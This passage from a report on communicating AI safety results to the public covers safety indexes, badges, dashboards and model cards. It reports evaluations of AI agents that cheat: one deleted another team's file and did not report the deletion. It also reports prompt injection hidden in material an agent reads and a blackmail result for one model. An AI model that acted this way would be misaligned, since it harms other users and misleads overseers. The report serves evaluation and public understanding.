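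Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best. They graded against fixed standards, not on a curve, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to points, with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for current harms |
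|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The letters in the table fit a rule of always rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have had a B- and only Mistral would have failed, so eWeek's headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), depends on the rounding rule. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its 2.28 in the new edition is a C in the table but a C+ in the report's text. A reader who sees the C may think that OpenAI has become less careful, though its score fell by only 0.03 points.

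Only four of the 37 indicators test how models behave. Most of the others concern the company, such as whether it protects whistleblowers and publishes the rules its models are meant to follow. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for choosing a chatbot. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but the experts gave both Chinese companies better grades for current harms, the domain that includes the four tests.

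Some news coverage kept these distinctions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explained who had graded the companies and on what evidence. eWeek said that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. In Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), the summary of a report from the news agency AFP said that Anthropic had "scored the highest in a semiannual safety ranking". This is accurate, but the summary didn't mention that the highest score was a C+.

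Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opened by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". The experts had said only that its practices were the best among nine companies, and had graded them C+. Krishan gave the C+ two paragraphs later and used the contrast to question Anthropic's record on military work, so careful readers would have understood the point. Anyone who stopped after the first sentence would have taken it as an endorsement.

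The same mistake can make a company look worse. The Independent ran the headline *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* on a story about the previous edition of the index, which didn't measure how much harm each company's AI does. The Future of Life Institute's own wording encourages such headlines. On its web page for the index, the institute writes that Mistral "scored dead last on safety", when "received the lowest grade for its safety practices" would have been accurate.

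Specialists also turn rankings into verdicts. The Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning organisation, keeps an index of how risky different models are. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest on it, the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called the model "the current safest frontier model". In November 2026 the center published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, which criticised Anthropic for racing to build AI that improves itself. Both statements can be right, since one concerns a model's test score and the other a company's conduct, but a reader who sees only "safe" and "not safe" will find them contradictory. Fortune (2025) distinguished the model from the company, writing that Anthropic "may have the safest model" but had recently acted in ways that could cast doubt on its commitment to safety.

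Indexes with similar names add to the confusion. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a "Safety Index" that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A company could do well on this index and badly on the Future of Life Institute's. If it advertised only its place on "the safety index," customers would not know which one it meant.

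### The case for and against expert grading

The institute admits to several weaknesses in its method. Companies control most of the evidence, so the experts can't always tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices private. The institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. The experts also choose their own weights, which makes the grades less consistent, because one expert may care most about a company's plans for advanced AI and another about its record of harm.

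Readers can't judge how much this matters, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. A C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming anyone.

The institute's campaigning also affects the grades. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree it is safe. A company could have sound safety practices and still disagree with the statement. These are only two of 37 indicators, but a newspaper that calls the grades "independent" should mention them.

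In its two-page summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it grades companies because competition may reward profit over safety. It wants to make safety practices visible and comparable and put pressure on companies' reputations. A letter grade suits this purpose because executives, investors and voters understand it at once. Expert judgement can also cover matters that no automatic test measures, such as whether anyone inside a company has the power to stop a release. These are good reasons to publish the grades for people who want to influence companies, but they don't make the grades suitable as advice on which chatbot to use.

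### What studies of labels have found

Research on food labels suggests that they help people compare products but can also lead people to trust a product more than they should. Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2018) asked more than 12,000 people in 12 countries to rank foods by nutritional quality, first without labels and then with one of five label designs. The Nutri-Score, a coloured scale from A to E, improved people's rankings the most. In an earlier American experiment, Roe, Levy and Derby (1999) found that a health claim on the front of a package made shoppers less likely to look at the nutrition facts. Some also credited the food with benefits that the claim hadn't mentioned. An AI badge could likewise discourage people from reading about a system's limitations.

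Studies of privacy labels have also had mixed results. Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010) tested different formats for privacy policies on 764 people, who found information faster and more accurately in standard tables than in ordinary policy text. But labels are unreliable if the checks behind them are weak. Edelman (2011) studied TRUSTe, a company whose seal told visitors that a website met its privacy standards. Websites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Edelman argued that TRUSTe checked applicants too loosely, so the seal attracted websites that needed to look honest.

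In a study of 1,371 people, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2021) tested the entries on a proposed security and privacy label for internet-connected devices such as cameras and speakers. Participants generally recognised which entries meant more risk, such as a maker selling customers' data. Their willingness to buy didn't always match the risk they perceived, partly because some protections seemed inconvenient. A study that measures only sales therefore can't show whether people understood the label.

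There is less direct evidence on AI labels. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The label increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, it eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about how well the AI performed. The survey did not measure whether people could use the label to tell a good system from a bad one. If the audit behind the label is weak, a large increase in trust is dangerous, especially when the stakes are high.

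Even a government-backed label can go to products that don't deserve it. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024), part of a US government report on holding AI developers to account, suggested that grading or certifying AI systems could help a market for trustworthy AI to grow, and cited ENERGY STAR, the American label for energy-efficient products, as a precedent. In 2010, government investigators submitted 20 fictitious products to ENERGY STAR, and 15 were certified, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme then began to require tests by independent laboratories. An AI label modelled on ENERGY STAR should require independent testing from the start.

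MIT's *AI Nutrition Label*, which summarises ImpactBench's results, presents the evidence better than most badges. It has separate entries for qualities such as factual accuracy, flattery and healthy use, and a caution that scores are "not a prediction for every person or conversation". According to Tech and Social Cohesion, readers can go from any grade to the test scenarios and the full transcripts. A single grade would have hidden that the ten models were within about 16 percentage points of each other on helpful behaviour but almost 39 points apart on avoiding harm.

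### Risk levels that look like safety ratings

Developers also assign their models levels that were never meant as ratings for customers. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under Level 2. It chose Level 3, and added stronger safeguards, because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to make biological or similar weapons. Many lay readers would assume that the higher level means Opus 4 is the safer model, as a three-star car is safer than a two-star car.

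Readers who learn that a higher level means more hazard can make the opposite mistake and conclude that Opus 4 is more dangerous to use. Its safeguards might make it harder to misuse than a less capable model with weaker safeguards, and the level doesn't measure whether it gives good advice to a teenager.

OpenAI's term "High capability" has the same problem. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Lay readers might take this as praise for its chemistry or as a sign of high risk to users. OpenAI meant that the model might help people cause severe harm, although the company had no definite proof, and that the model needed strong safeguards before release.

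Both companies need such levels for internal decisions, but neither should put them on a product page or in a headline without explaining them. For Opus 4, a plain explanation would work better than the level: "Anthropic could not rule out that this model could help someone make a biological weapon, so it added stronger protections. This is not a rating of how safe the model is for everyday use."

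### When to use a badge and when to refuse one

A badge works best for a single property of a fixed product, when someone other than the seller has tested it and the reader has a simple choice to make. "Passed an independent test of its age checks, May 2026" could be a useful badge for a parent. The badge should expire, because developers update chatbots often and an old pass may not apply to the current version. Singapore's security label for connected devices, for example, lasts only as long as the maker provides security updates, up to three years.

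If a badge has to combine several hazards, the publisher should stop good results from hiding a dangerous one. One way is to cap the overall grade at one step above the worst hazard grade. The chatbot that failed on 24% of self-harm prompts would get "Poor" for that hazard and at most "Fair" overall. The cap would make the overall grade a less precise average, but few parents want an average.

A publisher should withhold a badge if the margin of error covers more than one grade, or if the model recognised the test so often that its good behaviour proves little. It should also withhold one if the result covers only a company's policies but the badge would appear on a product. Stress-test results rarely suit badges either, because a rate from a staged attack means little without a description of the attack.

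For example, a badge that summarized Tern 3's fraud test as "Fraud safety: Fair" would alarm ordinary customers and give a bank almost no information. The company should publish two sentences instead: "In March, skilled testers got Tern 3 to help with fraud in 60 of 500 attempts, with account monitoring switched off. When they asked plainly, it helped with 1 of 50 requests."

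## Building a public dashboard

A dashboard is a web page that shows results for many models and tests side by side. Its publisher updates it as new models come out. It has room for facts that a badge leaves out, such as the test date and the number of attempts. But some visitors will never click past the first screen, so how the publisher orders results, weights tests and handles missing data affects what people conclude, even when every number is correct.

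### What to show first

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the Systemic Risk Index, a dashboard that opens with a letter grade and a score for each AI company. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, opens with separate tests and gives no overall grade. The Index is quicker to read, but a visitor may not know what the grade is for. The Tracker is more exact, although it only helps people who know what "indirect prompt injection" means.

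A dashboard would serve lay readers better if it let them choose a use, such as "helping a child with homework" or "reading my email". A parent who picked homework would see how a chatbot answers plain requests about self-harm, and someone who picked email would see how easily an attacker can hijack the chatbot. The publisher would have to decide which tests matter for each use and might sometimes get it wrong, but otherwise visitors would have to decide, and they know less about the tests.

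The first screen also has to show whether a high number is good. The top row of the Systemic Risk Index is labeled "Systemic risk" and gives Anthropic 73.5. Higher scores mean safer on this dashboard, but a newcomer could take 73.5 for a high risk. Gray Swan's dashboard uses the opposite scale, where lower is better.

### Whether to combine the scores

A composite score combines several metrics into one number, using chosen weights. In this invented example, each test score is the percentage of requests that a chatbot handled safely, so Tern 3's score of 88 for fraud means that it handled 88% of the fraud requests safely.

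| Chatbot | Fraud | Self-harm | Composite: 70% fraud, 30% self-harm | Composite: 30% fraud, 70% self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern 3 | 88 | 70 | 82.6 (1st) | 75.4 (3rd) |
| Plover | 80 | 80 | 80.0 (2nd) | 80.0 (2nd) |
| Heron | 70 | 90 | 76.0 (3rd) | 84.0 (1st) |

Changing the weights reverses the ranking, even though the chatbots are the same. A bank might prefer the first set of weights and a school the second. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because using them means treating the two harms as equally important.

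Weighting categories equally can also make some tests count far more than others. The published scores in the Systemic Risk Index are consistent with a simple average of four risk categories, each of which is an average of its own tests. The harmful manipulation category contains 11 graded tests and the loss of control category contains only one, so that single test makes up a quarter of a company's overall score, while each manipulation test makes up about 2%. The loss of control test consists of forced-choice questions on topics such as whether the model wants power or survival, which are weak evidence of whether people could lose control of it.

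An average can also misrepresent a model's behaviour. Google scored 97.2 on one test of direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm. It scored 24.6 on another test, which penalises answers that help the requester more than general knowledge would. The dashboard averages these to 60.9 and awards a B-, although one result is close to perfect and the other is poor. A dashboard for lay readers should show the separate results first and print the weights beside any composite score.

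### How to show missing tests

Suppose the publisher adds a privacy test to the invented table and weights all three tests equally. Tern 3 scores 61 on privacy and Heron scores 50, so their composites are 73 and 70. Nobody has tested Plover on privacy.

| How the publisher treats the gap | Plover's composite | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as zero | 53 | Tern 3, Heron, Plover |
| Fills in the other chatbots' average on the privacy test | 72 | Tern 3, Plover, Heron |
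| Averages only the tests that Plover took | 80 | Plover, Tern 3, Heron |

Plover can rank last, second or first, depending on how the dashboard handles its missing privacy result. Counting the gap as zero treats missing evidence as proof of failure, which is unfair if the evaluator had no access to the model. Leaving the test out rewards a developer for avoiding a hard test, since privacy was the worst result for both other models. Filling in the average gives Plover a result that nobody measured.

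The publisher could instead calculate the possible range. Plover's composite would be 53 if it failed every privacy question and 87 if it passed them all, so its place in the ranking is uncertain. The table should show "Not tested" with the reason, and only chatbots that have taken every test should get a composite.

Real dashboards have many missing results. Gray Swan's tracker has reports on 78 models, but its chemical-weapons test covers 54 and its test of cheating covers 20. It lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and only 8 for Gemini 4 Neon, so averaging each model's available results would compare the two on different sets of tests.

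Readers could make a similar mistake with the short summaries on the tracker's front page, which show three results per model, but not always the same three. The first result for Gemini 4 Neon is 5.7%, for chemical misuse, while the first for Gemini 4 Hydrogen is 18.6%, for cheating. A reader who compared these two figures would be comparing unrelated tests. The only test shown for both models is cheating, where Neon scored 8.0% and Hydrogen 18.6%.

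### Whether to rank

Sorting a table by score creates a ranking even if the publisher doesn't number the places. Those places can be very uncertain, as in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, a form of cheating in which an AI agent finds a way to look successful without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

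The test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score, 0.8%, followed by three more OpenAI models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 come next, tied at 4.1%. Gemini 4 Neon is eighth at 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is last at 62.8%.

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the other scores stayed the same, a true rate of 1.2% could put it as high as third, and 7.8% could put it as low as seventh. The other scores are uncertain too, so its rank is even less certain than this suggests. Overlapping ranges don't prove that two models are equally good because, as with METR's graph, comparisons on the same tasks are more certain than the separate ranges suggest. But the difference between fourth and sixth place is a poor reason for a visitor to choose one model over another. Chance in the sample is a much less plausible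 explanation for the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

Two models with the same score can also behave differently. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as one that cheated in 4% of runs of every scenario. A business whose work resembles the scenario where the first model always cheated would have good reason to avoid that model.

Publishers who want to rank models can give each one a range of places, such as "3rd to 7th of 20", or sort them into a few broad groups. Groups, like grades, make models just above and just below a boundary look more different than they are, so a range is better where there is room for it.

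The models' ranking also depends on the test. Gray Swan's prompt-injection test measures how often attackers succeed by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Faisal writes that the leaderboard "flips" on this test, but that goes too far, because the Claude models came close behind the two Gemini models and models with downloadable weights did poorly on both tests.

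Even two tests of cheating can rank companies differently. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK AI Security Institute ran 475 tests on each of several models, in which the model had to break into a computer system within set limits. Three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%. In Gray Swan's test, OpenAI's best models did better than Anthropic's. The British test used older models and different tasks, so the results don't conflict, but neither supports a general claim about which company's AI cheats least.

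*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) introduces another test, in which 13 models attempt tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. A column headed "Reward hacking" could contain results from any of these tests, so the heading should name the test.

### How to date and version results

A dashboard can look up to date while containing old results. Each result needs the test date and the exact versions of the model and the test. For example, Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark is at version 2.0, so scores from that version shouldn't share a trend line with scores from earlier versions.

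A dashboard score, like an AILuminate grade, can change even when the model hasn't. The Systemic Risk Index lets visitors adjust its scores for each model's capability, using figures from Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Emmerson and colleagues took those figures from version 4.3 in September 2026. If a new version rates a model as more capable, the model's adjusted safety score will fall.

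When a number changes, the publisher should keep the old one visible and say whether the change came from a new model version, a new test version or a corrected mistake. Gray Swan maintains a changelog and a page for reporting errors, but few lay readers will visit either. A note beside the score, such as "Corrected 2 December, previously 5%", would reach more of them.

### What visitors said they understood

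The Systemic Risk Index follows the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their legal duties on safety. Its four categories are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Emmerson and colleagues took 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks and used them to test 18 models in three stages:

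1. They gave each model the original questions. They left these results out of the scores, because the models might have met the questions in training.
2. They varied the questions by changing the wording, tone or framing, or by asking the model to reconsider its reply.
3. They put the same requests into invented workplace scenarios, with instructions, documents and some pressure to complete the task.

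Visitors can switch between a model's average score and its worst-case score, which uses only its lowest score on each question. The worst-case score is useful for judging a model that strangers will try to trick. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3.7 Flash both average about 72, but in the worst case Qwen falls to 49 and Llama to 36, so Llama's safeguards depend more on how someone asks.

The worst-case score can also mislead, because some rewritten questions no longer test the same thing as the originals. A human reviewer compared 96 rewritten questions with the originals and judged that 83% preserved the harm. For manipulation, only 8 of 16 simple rewordings preserved it. Since the worst case uses the lowest score, one faulty rewording can determine the result for a question.

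A slider also lets visitors choose how much a model's capability counts against it. The formula is:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

A dashboard can include a slider that adjusts safety scores for capability, giving low capability more weight as it moves from 0 to 1. Consider two invented models, one with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60, and the other with 70 and 20. With the slider at 0, they score 90 and 70. At 0.5, they score 60 and 75, so their order reverses. The adjustment is sensible because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, but at 1 the safety score no longer counts and the least capable model ranks first.

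Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements about it from 1 to 5. The table shows how many people chose 4 or 5 for each statement.

| What participants said | Number of 21 |
|---|---|
| They understood what the score represents | 20 |
| They could tell whether they were seeing the average or the worst case | 17 |
| They understood how that choice could change a ranking | 14 |
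| They could tell missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| The dashboard made clear that one overall score can't show an organisation is safe | 12 |
| They understood what the score does not represent | 10 |

These answers show only how well people thought they understood, as Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could feel sure they know what 73.5 means and still believe it is the percentage of safe answers in everyday use. A proper comprehension test would need questions with right and wrong answers, and the questionnaire had none. The researchers also recruited whoever was easy to reach. Even if the 21 respondents had been a random sample, the share of the wider population who would feel they understood the limits could be anywhere from about 28% to 68%.

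The gap between 20 and 10 is still informative because the same people answered both questions, so a general habit of overrating oneself can't easily explain it. They felt much surer of what the score meant than of its limits, even though the dashboard's designers had tried to make its assumptions visible. More sliders probably won't fix that, but a sentence beside the score explaining its limits might.

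### How the press reported Gray Swan's tracker

The front page of Gray Swan's tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, has a line under the name of each featured test explaining what the percentage counts. Most dashboards should copy this. For biological weapons, the percentage is the "chance of a break within one attempt", and for reward hacking it is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The line also gives the number of models and indicates that lower is better, but it omits the number of runs and the uncertainty.

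Gray Swan offers journalists press kits with a summary, charts, data and a line to cite, but some of the coverage still changed the units. Faisal wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated "in just 0.8% of scenarios". The 0.8% is the average share of runs in which the model cheated. It can't be a share of scenarios, because there were only 25 and each one is 4% of the total. A model that cheated in one of five runs in a single scenario, and in none of the others, would score 0.8%.

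The same article said that attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in "94.3% of 15 attempts". The figure is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds, as InternetUA correctly reported. It can't be the share of 15 attempts that succeeded, because 14 successes would be 93.3% and 15 would be 100%. A reader of Faisal's sentence would think that nearly every attack worked, but if the attempts were independent, a success rate of only about 17% per attack would be enough to produce the 94.3% figure.

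*AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a short article on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, reported both units correctly, giving a rate of 0.8% "across 25 test scenarios" and a 94.3% chance of hijacking under 15 different attacks. A press kit can help by supplying one finished sentence for each result, so that reporters can copy it instead of interpreting the chart.

Headlines brought other problems. Faisal's headline contrasts OpenAI and Anthropic with their "rivals", but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) has the line "The end of reward hacking?" under its headline. Reward hacking has not ended, since one of the tested models cheated in more than six out of ten runs.

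### Who pays for the tests

Visitors also need to know whether the tester has a reason to favour anyone. Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A developer unhappy with its public score could stop buying them, which gives Gray Swan a reason to score its customers leniently.

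Firms that rate companies on environmental and social matters also face conflicts of interest. Clarity AI's *Conflict of Interest Management* lists the temptation to alter ratings to keep clients, and separates analysts' pay from commercial results. MSCI's *Independence and Avoidance of Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2026) bars analysts from negotiating fees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, is stricter, saying that evaluators who work inside AI companies should have no other significant commercial business with them. A tester with many customers could meet Anthropic's condition, because it depends on no single customer, and still fail the Forum's. Neither document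 was written for public dashboards, but visitors could reasonably want the same assurances.

A dashboard's publisher can also be tied to developers through board seats and partnerships. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models hold the first four places on the reward-hacking test. Gray Swan is also working with Nvidia on 12 new benchmarks, yet it published the result for Nvidia's Nemotron, which was the worst on prompt injection. These ties aren't evidence that the scores are wrong. Outsiders can reuse the data behind the charts, but Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Readers therefore have to trust Gray Swan on some points, and a dashboard should mark its publisher's customers and partners in the table itself, not only on a policy page.

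### A specification for one row

The row below covers Tern 3's fraud test. The test version and the details about the evaluator are invented for the example.

| Part of the row | Entry | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tern 3, account monitoring off | Give the exact version and set-up |
| Question | Can skilled attackers get it to help with fraud? | Use everyday words and link to the named test |
| Result | 60 of 500 attacks worked (12%). Lower is better. | Give the count, the noun and the direction |
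| Range | 9% to 15%, allowing only for chance and treating attacks as independent | Widen it if successes cluster in a few requests |
| Comparison | Tern 2: 90 of 500. Tern 3 without attacks: 1 of 50 plain requests. | Use the same test, or name the difference |
| Place | None given | Print a range of places, or nothing |
| Date | Tested March 2026, test version 1.0 | Mark the row "old version" when the model changes |
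| Limits | Doesn't show how often fraud succeeds in ordinary use, or cover other harms | Keep this visible without a click |
| Tester | Outside evaluator, which paid for this test and sells others to Tern's developer | Disclose business ties in the row |

On a phone, the dashboard should show the result, range, date and limits together, but it can hide the comparison, the test version and the link until the reader taps. If nobody has run the test, the result should read "Not tested: the evaluator had no access", with no number or colour, and should not affect any total.

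## Writing a model card that ordinary readers can use

The model card or system card that a developer publishes with a new model covers dozens of tests, whereas a dashboard row covers one. These documents, such as the one with the blackmail result for Claude Opus 4, contain much of what a lay reader would want to know, but the information is hard to find.

### From two pages to two hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that each released model come with a one- to two-page record. Its nine headings included intended use, test data, performance and ethical concerns. The paper also called for separate results for different groups of people, because a model can do well on average and badly for some groups. One of its sample cards showed that an early program for spotting abusive comments did worse on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".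 Mitchell and colleagues hoped that engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model would all use the cards.

Many developers wrote little in the most useful parts of their model cards. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which found that developers tended to fill in the details of training and neglect the evaluations.

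The largest companies went to the other extreme and published very long cards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 had about 60 pages in 2023, and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had 319 in June 2026. Even a blogger who regularly reviews these documents skipped parts of Anthropic's card, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Outside researchers need the details to check results, but lay readers need a separate short version, and the summaries at the front don't yet meet that need.

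### Looking for a safety result

Two cards from September 2026 show the problem: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 210 pages | A web page of roughly 40,000 words |
| Summary | Pages 2 to 5 | Seven numbered points near the top |
| Conversations about self-harm | Page 66 | Section 4.1 |
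| Attacks hidden in emails or web pages | Page 81 | Section 5.2 |
| Misbehaviour by the model itself | Page 90 | "Alignment" section |

Suppose a parent wants to know how Claude handles a conversation about self-harm. Anthropic's summary mentions "user wellbeing" and calls the results for that whole area "mixed". The words "Suicide and self-harm" first appear in the table of contents. The names may also confuse the parent, because most of the summary is about Mythos 5.1, which only approved users can get directly. Fable 5.1, the public version, is the same model with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and hacking. The parent has to work out from this that the self-harm results probably apply to both.

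OpenAI's seven points are shorter, though they include phrases such as "Pareto improvement" and "steganographic CoT reasoning". OpenAI writes that the model applies age-appropriate limits for teenagers "more consistently" than its predecessor. From that, the parent can learn which model is better, but not how good either one is. The scores are in the body of the card, where OpenAI warns that it chose difficult cases and that the results don't estimate how often problems occur in typical use.

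Launch announcements contain even less. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as "low" on its launch page and referred readers to the 319-page card for the full assessment. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's launch page for the November models, has "Safety and alignment" as the sixth of its eight headings.

### What the law requires

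Anthropic's September card names two sets of rules that the company must meet. One is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. When they release a new model, they must publish basic facts such as its intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can publish all of this in a system card. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets developers remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security.

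"Catastrophic" here covers only incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer could therefore comply without publishing anything about self-harm.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each of their most advanced models. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary includes a high-level description of the risk assessment and the safeguards.

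Neither text requires a version that lay readers can follow, so a developer could satisfy both with a summary full of specialist terms. The EU is stricter about clinical trials, where its regulation requires whoever runs a trial to submit a summary that laypeople can understand along with the technical one. A similar clause in the rules for AI would at least oblige developers to write a lay summary.

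### A card tested on the public

Bogucka and colleagues designed a short Impact Assessment Card and compared it with a full report. The top of the card gives an AI system's name, purpose and risk level under the AI Act. The middle lists benefits, risks and the measures taken against each risk, with boxes marking who is affected. It also lists the data the system collects and the accuracy of its models. The bottom gives contact details for reporting a problem and lists any certificates, and a code links to the full report.

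The researchers recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each person read a card about one invented system and a report about another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognised faces and a camera that read number plates in the car park. After each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which format the writer had read.

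| Members of the public | Full report | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Email quality, from 1 to 5 | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Arguments per email | 1.57 | 2.34 |
| Average time | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 49 | 63 |
| Preferred this format | 30% | 70% |

The developers and compliance experts also wrote better emails with the card, at about 3.5 and 3.6 compared with 2.2 and 2.3.

The improvement is large, but a good email doesn't prove that its writer understood the system. Someone could misread an accuracy figure and still base a specific, well-organised argument on it. Emails also scored higher if they discussed risks and the measures against them, which the card prints side by side, so the card may have helped people find things to mention more than it helped them understand. One participant complained that a filled-in box without an explanation "was not useful".

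Shortening a card may also affect trust. Bogucka and colleagues cite an experiment by Bracamonte and others (2023) in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than longer ones but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading it. Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault, since some systems deserve it.

### The missing uncertainty

Wilson and colleagues criticise AI cards using risk science, the study of how to assess and communicate risk. They note that a 2024 design by Golpayegani and colleagues covers the likelihood and severity of risks but includes little about how uncertain those judgements are. They also criticise the Impact Assessment Card because its designers give little guidance on how to describe a risk. The criticism about uncertainty applies to this card too, because it shows accuracy as a single figure, although Bogucka and colleagues mention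 that confidence intervals could be added.

Wilson and colleagues' own example shows how much a reported rate of unfairness can depend on the definition used. They reanalysed a test in which a language model ranked the résumés of equally qualified Black and white men. When they counted a ranking as unfair if one group's selection rate was below 80% of the other's, about 55% of rankings were unfair, with a confidence interval of 54% to 57%. With a cut-off of two-thirds, which also has a statistical justification, the figure fell to about 21%. The narrow interval doesn't reflect this difference because it accounts only for chance in the sample, not for the choice of cut-off.

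One proposed report card has separate entries for the two kinds of uncertainty, but its designers admit that nobody has tested it. The sample card would probably puzzle lay readers because it puts "Minimal Variability" next to "High Uncertainty" and gives the 54% to 57% range without the 21%. A plain sentence would be better: "Between about 21% and 55% of rankings were unfair, depending on how large a gap you count as unfair."

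### The drug facts box

The best-tested template for a one-page summary is the drug facts box, created by the physicians Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch. It is a table that compares people who took a drug with people who took something else, usually a placebo. The box for Lunesta, a sleeping pill, describes a six-month trial in 788 adults with insomnia. Those on Lunesta fell asleep in 30 minutes on average, compared with 45 for those on a placebo, and slept 37 minutes longer. The box also compares side effects in the two groups.

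In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published two randomised trials of the drug facts box. They recruited American adults aged 35 to 70 by dialling random telephone numbers, and sent them real advertisements for two drugs. The control group got each advertisement with its usual page of small print, while the other group got it with a drug facts box instead.

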